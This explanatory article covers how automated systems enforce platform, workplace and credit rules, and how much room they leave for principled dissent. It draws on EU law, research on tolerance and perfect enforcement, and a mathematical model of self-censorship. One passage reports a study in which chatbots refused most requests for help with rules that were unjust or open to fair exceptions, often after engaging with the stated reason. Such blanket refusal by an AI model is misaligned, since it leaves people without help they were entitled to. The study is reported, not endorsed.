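# Room for dissent under automated enforcement of conduct rules

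## How automated systems enforce rules and what counts as dissent

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect rule-breaking, decide on the penalty, or both. Social media platforms use it to take down posts and close accounts. Employers use it to score and discipline workers, and credit bureaus, which score people on their repayment records, use it to lower borrowers' scores. These systems enforce conduct rules, which state how people must behave on a service, at work or as borrowers, whether or not the law requires the same. A penalty for breaking a conduct rule is called a sanction, and can be as light as showing a post to fewer people or as heavy as dismissal.

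People engage in principled dissent when they argue against a conduct rule, or openly break it, because they think it is wrong and are willing to say why. How much room a system leaves for this depends on whether people can argue or break the rule without facing a sanction heavy enough to silence them, and on whether they have some chance of changing the rule.

### From a written rule to a revised one

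Enforcement begins when someone writes a rule. A detector later finds an apparent breach, and software or a person decides what to do. A sanction follows, and the institution notifies the person concerned, who may appeal. Finally, the institution revises the rule or leaves it unchanged.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in normative multi-agent systems*, describe a platform that bans explicit images and counts female nipples as explicit. The rule also catches videos about breast self-examination and pictures of breastfeeding, so activists post images that break it, knowing that a ban will follow. Suppose the platform's software flags one activist's photograph, and the platform deletes it and suspends the account. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, governs much of this process. Under the text published by the Council of the European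 Union, the platform must describe its restrictions and the tools it uses to enforce them in its terms and conditions. It must also send the activist a statement of reasons that names the clause, explains why the photograph breaches it and discloses any use of software in the decision. The activist then has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and Article 20 of the Act forbids the platform from using software alone to decide the complaint.

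One route to revising a rule on Facebook and Instagram is through the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of both platforms. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that its in-depth reviews include recommendations to Meta, and that Meta can also ask the Board for advice on a policy.

The same chain exists in workplaces. In a hypothetical warehouse, packers may not leave a scanner idle for more than ten minutes in an hour. On a very hot afternoon, one packer stops for twenty minutes and tells the shift lead that the limit is unsafe in such heat. The scanner log shows twenty idle minutes, so the software issues a warning, lowers the packer's score and sends a message to the handset giving the rule and the time. The packer appeals. A manager checks the log, finds it accurate and upholds the warning. Whether the limit changes depends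 on someone passing the packer's reason to the people who set it.

Suppose a borrower withholds the last instalment on a sofa that arrived broken. The contract sets a due date for each instalment. The lender's system records a missed payment and reports it to a credit bureau, whose model lowers the borrower's score. The borrower gets a notice and disputes the entry. If the bureau checks only whether the payment arrived, the dispute fails. To revise the rule, the bureau would have to change how its model treats disputed debts for everyone.

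Platforms vary greatly in how much of the enforcement process they automate, and their own records of it are poor. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok recorded 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Pinterest recorded 99% as cases that people had found and software had only partly decided, but reported elsewhere that it relied very heavily on full automation. X recorded nearly all of its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible because it acted on the same day the content appeared. A news report, heise online's *50 million times right*, reports that platforms make half of their moderation decisions without human control, though that figure is rough given the poor records.

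### Whose rules these are

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions, rather than to remove content that someone had reported as illegal. The activist in the example broke a contract with a company that wrote the rule, runs the detector and hears the first appeal, so a dissenter has to persuade the same party at every step.

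The 99% figure counts the ground that a platform chose to cite. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites earlier research that put the figure even higher, at over 99.8%. It suggests, plausibly, that companies can invoke their own terms more easily than statutes that differ between member states. Some of the content was probably illegal as well. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Pinterest told regulators they file content under their terms when it breaks both the law and their policies. The EU's database of these statements has an optional yes-or-no field for whether content that broke a platform's terms was also illegal. Only Snapchat systematically answered yes, in 28.9% of cases. A no would show that the platform did not consider the content illegal, but of the 25 real statements examined in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), one per platform, 20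 lacked a no. Platforms therefore cite their own rules in nearly all cases, but nobody can tell from these records how much of the removed material was lawful.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A false positive is a case that a detector flags when no breach occurred. Precision is the share of enforced cases that were real breaches, and recall is the share of real breaches that the system caught.

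Ranucci and colleagues had a language model read passages from platforms' terms and flag those that dealt with any of the harms on an official EU list. One of the researchers then read 75 of the passages without seeing the model's labels. The model had flagged 60 of them. The researcher agreed on 37 and found nothing relevant in the other 23, which were false positives, so precision was about 62%. The researcher found nothing that the model should have flagged among the remaining 15 passages, so recall was 100%, though the researchers point out that 15 passages are too few to put much trust in that figure. If the 60 flagged passages had been people's posts and the platform had removed them, 23 people would have lost a post that broke no rule.

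A detector can have high precision but low recall. Trujillo and colleagues collected figures that platforms reported about themselves. Facebook reported a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52, meaning its tools were nearly always right when they flagged something but missed about half of what they should have found. YouTube reported a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.0015 for users' content. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.0000, which is the share of all items, flagged or not, that its tools judged correctly. This accuracy figure is not very informative, because where almost everything on a service is innocent, a tool that flagged nothing would score nearly as well.

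None of these measures distinguishes dissent from other rule violations. The activist's photograph broke the rule, so its removal counts as a success, and a detector with perfect precision and recall would remove every such protest.

### Four ways to break a rule, and the person who broke none

Slavkovik and colleagues sort intentional rule-breaking into four types. Most of their examples involve machines because they write about settings that people share with artificial agents. A driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road merely to arrive sooner commits a direct violation. If the same taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency, that is a justified exception. The activists' posts are civil disobedience. The fourth type is trolling, as when the owner of a car has it break every speed limit to show that fines mean nothing to the rich. Slavkovik and colleagues treat people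 who break a rule without knowing that it applies as a separate group, and propose a milder response and better information for them. The table compares the types and adds the person wrongly accused, whom the typology omits.

| Case | Reason the person gives | Wants to be seen? | Attitude to the sanction | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | None that would justify it | No | Hopes to avoid it | Sanction, and check the monitoring |
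| Justified exception | Why no sanction should follow this time | Indifferent | Expects a waiver | Record the breach, waive or reduce the sanction, keep the rule |
| Civil disobedience | Why the rule should change | Yes | Accepts it | Sanction, and log the protest for those who review the rule |
| Trolling | None | Yes | Seeks it | Sanction, and keep it out of the reform log |
| Wrongly accused | "I did not do it" | Varies | Disputes it | None proposed |

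*Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, uses a common definition of civil disobedience, which is an open violation of law together with a willingness to submit to punishment. Principled dissent is broader because it also includes people who break a rule openly and explain why, but still fight the ban. People can also dissent by following rules in an exaggerated, literal way, which is the article's subject. A system that detects breaches will not find this kind of protest because no rule has been broken.

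The narrow definition affects how the system proposed by Slavkovik and colleagues classifies breaches. The system establishes whether a breach occurred, assigns it a type and routes it to the matching response. A breach counts as civil disobedience only if the person declares it publicly, presents it as a bid to change the rule, signals readiness to accept the sanction and offers an explanation that holds up when checked against the evidence. If any of these is missing and the case fits no other type, the system classes it as a direct violation. Reviewers first try to fill gaps in the record, but poor evidence still makes a case more likely to be classed as ordinary rule-breaking. A dissenter who appeals against a ban may also lose the civil disobedience label. The design is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested how often it would misclassify people.

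The paper leaves out the wrongly accused because it explicitly assumes an institution that makes no mistakes. Real institutions make them. A case summary on Cyrilla, an online collection of digital-rights law, describes a post that Meta removed under its rule on dangerous organisations, although the post mentioned no such organisation. After two cases about posts for Eating Disorders Awareness Week, the Oversight Board warned that Meta could wrongly remove public-interest speech during such campaigns. People who discuss a forbidden subject to warn about it, or to criticise the rule, use much the same words and pictures as people who break the rule. Some of the wrongly accused are therefore dissenters who only argued against the rule.

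### Why the act alone does not settle the type

The table distinguishes the types by reasons, publicity and attitudes to punishment, none of which a scanner log records. The log would show the same twenty idle minutes whether the packer was watching football, helping an injured colleague, protesting about the heat, goading the manager, or still working after the scanner lost its connection. A better detector would measure the twenty minutes more exactly but would still not show which of these had happened, except perhaps the lost connection.

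Software can consider context as well as the act itself, such as a caption that identifies the act as a protest or an account history that shows a pattern of provocation. But captions help only people who thought to explain themselves at the time, and once a platform treats declared protest more leniently, anyone can copy the wording.

Language models can at least read a stated reason, but they don't necessarily give it weight. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 configurations of chatbots for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed without authority or open to a fair exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases, but commonly still refused. The scenarios were synthetic and the chatbots were not enforcing anything, so this is only indirect evidence about moderation software.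 It suggests that giving a model the reasons will not be enough unless it is also instructed or trained in how to use them.

### Appealing the decision or challenging the rule

People who want a sanction lifted can argue that the institution misapplied the rule to their case (an error appeal) or that the rule itself is wrong, even if the institution applied it correctly (a rule challenge).

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, illustrate this distinction with exam cheating. A student who did not cheat can appeal to the school's own principle of failing only cheats. Someone who argues that schools should not penalise the use of generative AI in exams is challenging the principle itself. They address the first kind of complaint and identify three kinds of evidence that should sway a decision-maker: wrong data about the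 person, relevant facts that the decision ignored, and equally good models that disagree about the case. A borrower whose lender has recorded the wrong income can use the first. The borrower with the broken sofa might try the second, if the lender accepts that a dispute over goods bears on whether someone repays debts. Otherwise, the borrower can only challenge the rule. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly narrows the term, defining contestability by the information a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. It treats whether anyone should use the system at all as a separate question.

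Complaints under the Digital Services Act are mainly appeals against mistakes in enforcement. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse its decision if the content was neither illegal nor incompatible with the platform's terms, or if the person's conduct did not warrant the measure. The activist's photograph was incompatible with the terms, so the first ground fails. The second might get the account restored, if suspension was too harsh for one photograph. The activist could also cite the Act's requirement that platforms enforce their terms with due regard to freedom of expression. These arguments all concern how the platform applied the rule, so the European Commission's count of reversals, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions, cannot show whether any rule changed.

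Some complaints fit neither kind neatly. Pattison and colleagues distinguish rules with defective content from sound rules that an authority applies unfairly, for instance selectively or retroactively, and both from justified exceptions. Selective enforcement is an error in the individual case, but proving it requires evidence of how the institution treated other people, and the complainant rarely has their files. Someone who asks for an exception admits breaking the rule and accepts the rule itself. An error appeal can consider that request only if the rule, or the policy for enforcing it, provides for exceptions.

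Challenging a rule also tends to take more than one person. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI systems. The experts thought that individual complaints mostly serve the person complaining and have less potential to change a system. They considered collective action, such as class actions, better suited to contesting a pattern of decisions, but thought EU jurisdictions had not explored it enough. The study covered AI in the public sector, where a public body is at least responsible for the policy. A private company may have no procedure for hearing such a challenge to its rules.

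*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes to connect the two kinds of complaint through petitions to amend the rules and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. In the imagined warehouse, the register would show that the manager upheld the warning, that the packer had objected to the ten-minute limit itself, and what the people who set the limit did about that objection.

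## Deciding whether a system should leave room to break its rules

The activist in the earlier example could break the rule on explicit images only because the platform published the photograph before checking it. If the software had scanned the image first, nobody would have seen the protest. Legal scholars use the term perfect enforcement for a system that prevents or penalises every breach of a rule. No real system achieves this, but software comes close enough in some settings that a designer must choose whether to aim for it or set a tolerance, the amount of deviation that goes unpunished.

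### Preventing an act and punishing it

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, known for the argument that software regulates people much as law does, pointed out that nobody can disobey a rule once a designer has made breaking it impossible. Calo, in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, gives two examples. Rosa Parks never gets to the front of the bus, and the tax that Henry David Thoreau refused to pay comes straight out of his wages. (Police in fact arrested Parks for keeping a seat further back, but the point holds.)

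Calo also discusses Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. A federal commission found that a historic enforcement effort had failed to stop people drinking, and repeal soon followed. A few years later, a doctor noticed that workers who handled disulfiram, a chemical used in making rubber, fell ill when they drank and that most gave up alcohol. Calo doubts that officials would have thought of adding disulfiram to the water supply even if they had known about its effect in time. Doing so would have ended mass disobedience, and with it the clearest evidence that much of the country rejected the ban.

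Lessig's objection applies fully only to prevention. *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (Zittrain, 2008) distinguishes designs that block an act in advance from surveillance that reports it afterwards. Between the two are orders to alter devices people already own, as when a Texas court told the satellite company EchoStar to disable video recorders in its customers' homes. A driver caught by a traffic camera can still explain or deny the offence in court, but a driver whose car cannot exceed the speed limit has no such opportunity, because no offence occurs.

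In practice, the line between prevention and punishment depends on timing. A platform that deletes a photograph two seconds after it appears has punished a breach rather than prevented it, but hardly anyone will have seen the photograph. Prevention still allows some forms of dissent, since people can criticise a rule they cannot break. The table shows what remains possible under different kinds of enforcement.

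| What the system does | Example | Can people break the rule openly? | Can they knowingly accept the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the act | A filter rejects the activist's photograph before publication | No, they can only try | There is no penalty to accept |
| Undoes the act | The platform deletes the photograph an hour later | Yes, for an hour | Yes, if the platform tells them |
| Penalises the act and gives notice | The packer's handset shows a warning | Yes | Yes |
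| Penalises the act silently | The platform shows the activist's posts to fewer people | Yes, but to a smaller audience | No, because they do not know about it |

### Rules that turn out to be wrong

A system that enforces good rules thoroughly will enforce bad ones just as thoroughly. Zittrain describes a service, sponsored by the US government, that helped Iranians bypass their government's internet filters. Its operators did not want people using it for pornography, so it blocked every web address containing the letters "ass", including usembassy.state.gov. Zittrain also asks what would have happened if censors had been able to destroy every copy of *Candide* or *Ulysses*. Officials later lifted the bans on those books, but that would have helped little if no copies had survived.

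The example of the books supports keeping removed material more than it supports tolerating breaches. A platform could enforce its rule against every post and still store what it removes, so that a later reviewer can restore it. Zittrain's discussion of "tolerated uses", a term from the legal scholar Tim Wu, supports tolerance more directly, because the leniency it describes benefits the party that the rule protects. Media companies often could not decide whether clips on YouTube were harming or promoting their programmes. They could wait because YouTube had to act only when they complained, whereas automatic blocking would have made the decision for them.

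Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that legal systems need some rule-breaking to develop. Under apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the United States, the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves, and the people who suffered under them needed some disobedience to be heard. Custers compares legal development to evolution, in which deviations from a rule supply variation, as mutations do in a species, and a kind of natural selection follows when institutions stop enforcing the rule or abolish it. For example, many Western countries stopped prosecuting blasphemy in the 1970s and 1980s, and many of them have since repealed the offence.

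The comparison with natural selection holds in that people who revise rules learn little about the alternatives if nobody ever deviates. But longer legs help an antelope escape predators whether or not anybody notices them, while a breach changes a rule only if someone notices it, understands the reason for it, and has the power and the will to change the rule. If the warehouse scanners fail for a day and the packers rest as long as they like, the managers learn nothing about the ten-minute limit. The analogy therefore supports tolerating breaches that an institution sees and examines, but gives little support to letting breaches go unnoticed.

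Selection also works differently for company rules than for laws. Custers measures a legal system's survival by its public support, but a company may keep an unpopular rule because its advertisers like it. A change in public opinion could explain both the lax enforcement of blasphemy laws and their repeal, so their history doesn't show that lax enforcement caused the repeal. Repeal doesn't require lax enforcement either, since Prohibition ended after years of heavy enforcement.

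Custers accepts that most deviations have no merit and that evolution does not always bring improvement. Custers also rejects any right to break the law, because rules would be pointless if people could choose which ones to follow. Enforcers would have the discretion instead, and they would start from compliance and explain each departure from it. That may work for a judge who did not write the law, but on a platform the company whose rule is being criticized would have that discretion.

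### One speed limit, 52 programs

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether a designer could avoid the question of tolerance by coding a rule exactly as written. They chose a very simple rule, the speed limit. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, 52 programmers worked separately on data from an hour-long commute, and each wrote a program that issued mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, and another was told to follow its intent.

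*We Robot Conference* (Robohub, 2013) reports that the programmers all had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, but their programs issued very different numbers of tickets, from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Much depended on whether a programmer treated a run of such readings as one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver stays two miles an hour over the limit for ten minutes, one program would issue a single ticket and another would issue 600.

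*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a typical driver could have received over 500 speeding tickets in an hour. The route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none. The tickets were mock and the data came from a single commute, so the experiment doesn't show how real enforcement systems behave. But it shows that programmers set a tolerance whenever they decide how to count violations, even if nobody has asked them to. Rules about hate speech or explicit images leave far more to interpretation than a speed limit does.

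Hartzog and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote many existing laws on the assumption that police would catch few offenders and let some of them off. Automation makes that assumption false, but the penalty usually stays the same. If police catch one speeding driver in a hundred and the fine is $100, speeding costs an average of $1 each time. A camera that catches everyone raises the average to $100, even though nobody has voted for a harsher law.

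Enforcement consists of surveillance, analysis of the evidence and action against the offender. One proposal is that whoever automates one of these stages should deliberately keep another slow and human. In Modesto, California, a contractor's red-light cameras flagged about 40 cars a day, and a police officer checked each case and rejected about a fifth of them. Iowa City went further and prohibited automated traffic enforcement unless an officer was present, witnessed the breach and issued the ticket on the spot.

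The officer in Modesto rejected cases because the photograph was poor, another vehicle blocked the view or the breach was too close to call. This review protected people from mistaken tickets, but someone who ran the light in protest would still have got one. Inefficiency is also a crude way to protect dissent, because a short-staffed system spares people by luck rather than for their reasons, and can delay their appeals. In 2015, Hartzog and colleagues wanted people involved partly because machines could not take context into account, but that argument is weaker now that language models can read a caption or a stated excuse.

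### If software could write the perfect rule

Better software might make tolerance unnecessary by fixing the rule's defects. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, examines the hopes that AI could make laws precise enough to give a single correct answer in every case, and that it could steer behaviour so well that nobody deviates. Günther takes an example from Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who in 2017 described "micro-directives", instructions that software calculates for one person at one moment. A driver with twelve years' experience might get a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m.

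Micro-directives could deal with many justified exceptions. One could lengthen the packer's break as the warehouse got hotter, so the packer would no longer need to violate the rule. But a more precise rule would not satisfy the activist, who objects to the ban's aim.

Personal rules would also make it harder for people to object together. Günther warns that solidarity would break down, because people would not know which directives applied to anyone else and could not put themselves in another person's position. Packers who share a ten-minute limit can compare experiences and protest as a group. If each had a different limit that changed by the hour, they would first have to find out whether they had the same complaint.

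Günther also warns that people who never have to apply a rule themselves could lose the ability to judge it, but offers no measurements to support this prediction. Günther treats the matter as one of degree, and accepts that it would be hard to argue publicly against technology that slows a speeding car or stops a drunk driver from starting one.

### The case for enforcing every breach

Officials with discretion may use it unfairly. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who describes how police use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes, and how stops based on race alienate whole communities. Joh saw automated traffic enforcement as a way to change this. Calo names Joh among several scholars who favour regulating through design because it is less discriminatory or more effective. Zittrain opposes perfect enforcement but accepts that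 cameras may be fairer because drivers cannot get special treatment because of their race, wealth or gender.

Some discretion remains under automation, as the 52 programs show. People still decide where to put the cameras and what counts as a breach. But they make those decisions once for everyone, and an auditor can examine them more easily than thousands of separate decisions at the roadside. A designer can likewise write tolerance into the system as a rule that applies to all users. Where staff do make exceptions, Custers suggests using software to register them, which would let the institution check whether some groups get more leniency than others. Bias is therefore a strong argument against unrecorded favours, but a much weaker one against a tolerance that applies to everyone.

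A more serious objection is that leaving room to break a rule can harm the people it protects. When the Iowa Senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras, supporters of the ban said that drivers deserved a sporting chance of getting away with an offence, while opponents predicted more traffic deaths. Likewise, a platform that overlooks insults to leave room for protest may also leave more hate speech online, harming targets who did not choose this leniency.

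The best reply is to set tolerance rule by rule. Custers thinks society should decide which laws require unconditional compliance and which should not be perfectly enforced. A warehouse might tolerate no breaches of its forklift speed limit, because a speeding forklift can kill someone, but overlook some idle scanners, which mainly reduce the company's output. Another option is to act only when an injured party complains, as US copyright law allows YouTube to do. That suits a film studio with a legal department much better than a teenager who would have to report hundreds of abusive messages one at a time. Where victims are unable or afraid to complain, tolerance for dissenters does harm them, and the designer has to decide whether to accept that harm.

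Some people would enforce every rule because they think equal treatment requires it. If two packers each leave a scanner idle for twenty minutes, it seems unfair to punish only the one who gives no reason. Custers also warns that people take rules less seriously when the gap between the rule and its enforcement grows too wide. One reply is that workers with identical scanner logs can have very different reasons for the idle time, but excusing people for their reasons favours those who explain themselves well.

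Civil disobedience largely avoids this difficulty because the protester does not ask for an exemption. A platform could penalize the activist like everyone else, as long as the penalty is light enough for the activist to keep arguing and someone with power over the rule hears the objection. Equal enforcement conflicts with room for dissent mainly when the standard penalty is severe, such as closing an account after a single breach.

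A final argument for strict enforcement concerns the rule of law. As Zittrain presents it, people who dislike a law should try to have it repealed instead of welcoming the difficulty of enforcing it. Zittrain answers that many countries lack democratic lawmaking and independent courts, and that technology built for strict enforcement in free societies will spread to them. Platforms and employers in free countries also make rules without a vote. Their users and workers can leave, but many would lose their audience or income. The rule-of-law argument is stronger where an institution has a real procedure for changing its rules.

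### Accepting a penalty that nobody sees

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. He expected protesters to accept the legal consequences, because this shows that they respect the legal system as a whole. Martin Luther King, writing from jail in Birmingham in 1963, also called for breaking unjust laws openly and accepting the penalty, in order to arouse the conscience of the community. Thoreau, who spent a night in jail for not paying a tax, cared more about refusing to take part in injustice. Some later philosophers, including Kimberley Brownlee, deny that civil disobedience requires people to accept punishment.

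Rawls had in mind a nearly just democratic society, whose citizens have some reason to respect its laws in general. It is harder to see why users owe the same respect to a company's terms and conditions, so designers should be wary of requiring acceptance before taking a protest seriously.

Automation alone does not stop protesters who want to accept the penalty. A protester can speed past a camera, wait for the fine and pay it in front of reporters. Secrecy is a much bigger problem. If a platform secretly shows an activist's posts to fewer people, the activist may think the public has lost interest, and the public sees no punishment that might trouble its conscience. The activist could show sincerity by announcing in advance that any penalty is welcome, but could not show anyone the penalty. In the European Union, platforms must normally tell people about such restrictions, because the Digital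 Services Act's duty to give reasons covers reduced visibility as well as removal.

Automatic penalties also remove the officials who would otherwise have to face the protester. Zittrain points out that governments have traditionally needed many people to enforce their will, and that some of those people report abuses or refuse to carry out orders. When Parks kept her seat, a driver had to call the police, officers had to arrest her and a judge had to convict her. Each had to consider what they were doing and could have hesitated. Software can suspend ten thousand protesters before anyone at the company knows there is a protest. Telling the protesters about the penalty doesn't solve this problem unless someone at the company also reads their reasons.

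### Questions to answer before setting a tolerance

Hartzog and colleagues warn that automated systems are hard to change once institutions have adopted them. A designer should therefore answer these questions for each rule before building anything.

1. Does the system need to prevent the act, or would a penalty afterwards be enough? Prevention makes most sense when the harm is grave and nobody can undo it. Zittrain accepts that complete elimination would be ideal for child abuse images, leaked medical records and nuclear weapon designs.

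2. Who gets hurt when a breach goes unpunished, and can they complain safely? If the answer is a vulnerable person who cannot, the tolerance should be small or zero, and dissenters will need another way to object.

3. What counts as one breach? The answer should be in the specification, because otherwise each programmer will supply a different one.

4. Did someone choose the penalty on the assumption that most breaches would go unnoticed? If so, it needs to fall as detection improves.

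5. Who will see the breaches that the system tolerates, and can that person change the rule? If nobody looks at them, the tolerance may make life easier for people who break the rule but will do little to improve it.

6. Will people know what the tolerance is? Zittrain cites the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, who saw an advantage in threatening a severe penalty publicly and then showing mercy that nobody has advertised, since people with good excuses benefit and everyone else still obeys. But dissenters cannot rely on mercy they have not heard of, and secret leniency makes favouritism harder to detect. Publishing the tolerance solves those problems, at the risk that people treat it as the new limit.

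## Predicting who complies, who self-censors and who defies

The amount of dissent that remains under a policy depends on how people respond to it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how people respond to a policy set by an authority, such as a government, employer or platform. Each person either acts as they wish or self-censors, holding back to avoid a penalty.

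### What each side weighs

The model places every act on a scale from 0, no dissent, to 1, the most dissent possible. It uses six quantities.

| Quantity | Symbol | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired dissent | *d* | 0 to 1 | How far a person would go if there were no penalties |
| Expressed dissent | *x* | 0 to *d* | How far the person actually goes |
| Boldness | *b* | Above 0 | How much the person cares about acting as they wish, compared with avoiding a penalty |
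| Tolerance | *t* | 0 to 1 | The level of dissent up to which the authority punishes nobody |
| Surveillance | *v* | 0 to 1 | The chance that the authority notices even the mildest act |
| Severity | *s* | Above 0 | How heavy the penalty is |

Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so the chance of being seen rises with it:

chance of being seen = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *x*

With surveillance at 0.5, the authority sees 60% of acts at 0.2 on the scale and every act at 1.

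A person's utility, the score that they try to make as high as possible, is:

*b* × (1 − *d* + *x*) − penalty

The part in brackets equals 1 when people do exactly what they want, and it falls by however much they hold back. The authority's utility is:

−*k* × (everyone's expressed dissent) − (all the penalties it imposes)

The authority therefore dislikes both dissent and having to punish it. The number *k*, which Daymude and colleagues call adamancy, is the weight the authority gives to dissent relative to punishment.

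Penalties take one of two forms. Under uniform punishment, everyone the authority catches above the tolerance gets the same penalty, *s*. Under proportional punishment, the penalty is *s* × (*x* − *t*), so it grows with the size of the breach, as speeding fines often do.

### When every breach costs the same

People whose desired dissent is within the tolerated limit act as they wish and count as compliant in the model. Under uniform punishment, everyone else does best either to stop at the limit or to express all the dissent they desire. Each step above the limit adds the same benefit and the same expected penalty, so if the first step is worth taking, every later step is too.

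Stopping at the limit gives a utility of *b* × (1 − *d* + *t*). Going all the way gives *b* − *s* × (*v* + (1 − *v*) × *d*). Defiance is the better choice when

*d* > (*b* × *t* + *v* × *s*) / (*b* − (1 − *v*) × *s*)

as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it isn't, nobody with that boldness defies.

Suppose everyone in a population has a boldness of 1, with surveillance at 0.5, severity at 0.6 and tolerance at 0.2. Someone who wants to express dissent *d* gets a utility of 1.2 − *d* by stopping at the limit and 1 − 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5*d*), or 0.7 − 0.3*d*, by defying. Defying is better when *d* is above about 0.71, so people between 0.2 and 0.71 self-censor down to 0.2, and people above 0.71 defy.

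If the tolerance rises to 0.4, stopping at the limit gives 1.4 − *d*, so defying is better only if 0.7*d* is more than 0.7. That requires a desired dissent above 1, which the scale does not allow, so nobody defies.

If desired dissent is spread evenly from 0 to 1, average expressed dissent is the average of the group averages, weighted by each group's share of the population.

| Group | Tolerance 0.2 | Tolerance 0.4 |
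|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.020 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.080 |
| Self-censor | 0.514 × 0.2 = 0.103 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240 |
| Defy | 0.286 × 0.857 = 0.245 | None |
| Average for everyone | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Widening the permitted zone has reduced total dissent. People with milder objections say more than before, but those with the strongest objections, who used to say everything, now stop at the new limit. With these numbers, a tolerance of 0.4 produces the least dissent. A tolerance of zero would produce average dissent of 0.41, because more than half the population would defy it, and a tolerance of 0.6 would produce 0.42.

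The result depends on many people having strong objections. If nobody's desired dissent were above 0.71, there would be no defiers to bring into compliance, and a wider zone could only increase expression. Still, the example shows that counting breaches can be a misleading way to measure success. At a tolerance of 0.4, the authority would record no breaches, but the share of people holding back would have risen from 51% to 60%.

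Whether anybody defies a uniform penalty depends on whether anyone's boldness is greater than *s* / (1 − *t*), which is 0.75 at the lower tolerance and exactly 1 at the higher one. This threshold doesn't depend on surveillance because the authority always sees the most extreme act. More surveillance can reduce the number of defiers, but it can't deter the most extreme ones.

Uniform penalties deter moderate protest more than extreme protest. The warehouse scanner from the earlier example records every idle minute, so surveillance is 1 and the threshold for defiance simplifies to *t* + *s* / *b*. On the scale, 0 means working the whole hour and 1 means stopping for all of it, so the ten-minute limit is a tolerance of about 0.17. With severity still at 0.6, a packer with a boldness of 1 would defy only if they wanted to stop for more than 46 minutes. The packer who stopped for twenty would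 need a boldness above 3.6. Anyone less bold would not find ten extra minutes worth the penalty, which is the same as for fifty extra minutes.

### When the penalty grows with the breach

Proportional punishment reverses who defies. Both the chance of being seen and the penalty now rise with each step above the limit, so the expected penalty climbs faster and faster while the benefit of each step stays the same. Past a certain point, another step is no longer worth it. Daymude and colleagues put that tipping point at

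½ × [ *t* + (*b* − *v* × *s*) / ((1 − *v*) × *s*) ]

People whose desired dissent is above the tolerance but below the tipping point defy the rule. Those who want to dissent beyond the tipping point stop there, so they break the rule but still hold back part of what they want to say. This partial self-censorship never happens under uniform punishment. If the tipping point is at or below the tolerance, everyone who wants to exceed the tolerance stops at it.

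With boldness at 1, surveillance at 0.5, severity at 0.6 and tolerance at 0.2, the tipping point is about 1.27. That is beyond the top of the scale, so everyone above the tolerance defies. The same severity is a much weaker threat here, because the heaviest possible penalty is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and small breaches bring very small penalties.

Doubling the severity to 1.2 lowers the tipping point to 0.43. People whose objections are between 0.2 and 0.43 now do as they wish, and people with stronger objections stop at 0.43. Someone who wanted to go to 1 would gain 0.57 by doing so, but their expected penalty would rise by 0.76.

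An institution would therefore see different kinds of protest under uniform and proportional punishment, even if its users had the same opinions. Under uniform punishment, many people would go right up to the limit and perhaps a few would breach it in extreme ways, while under proportional punishment there would be a cluster of moderate breaches. The institution could easily mistake either pattern for a direct reflection of people's opinions.

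The formula for the tipping point does not work when surveillance is perfect, because it would divide by zero. In that case, people whose boldness is at least equal to the severity do exactly as they wish, and everyone else stops at the limit.

### An authority that adjusts its policy

So far the policy has been fixed. If the authority can choose any policy, it can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it and threatening a penalty so severe that nobody risks it. The severity has to exceed the largest value of boldness times desired dissent in the population if punishment is uniform, or the greatest boldness if punishment is proportional. Because nobody dissents, the authority never has to carry out the threat, and both of its costs are zero. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy, provided that people believe the threat.

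Real authorities don't know how bold everyone is, and many could not introduce such a policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that starts with a random moderate policy and adjusts it by trial and error. In each round, it picks tolerance, surveillance or severity at random and changes it slightly. If its total cost rises, the authority undoes the change.

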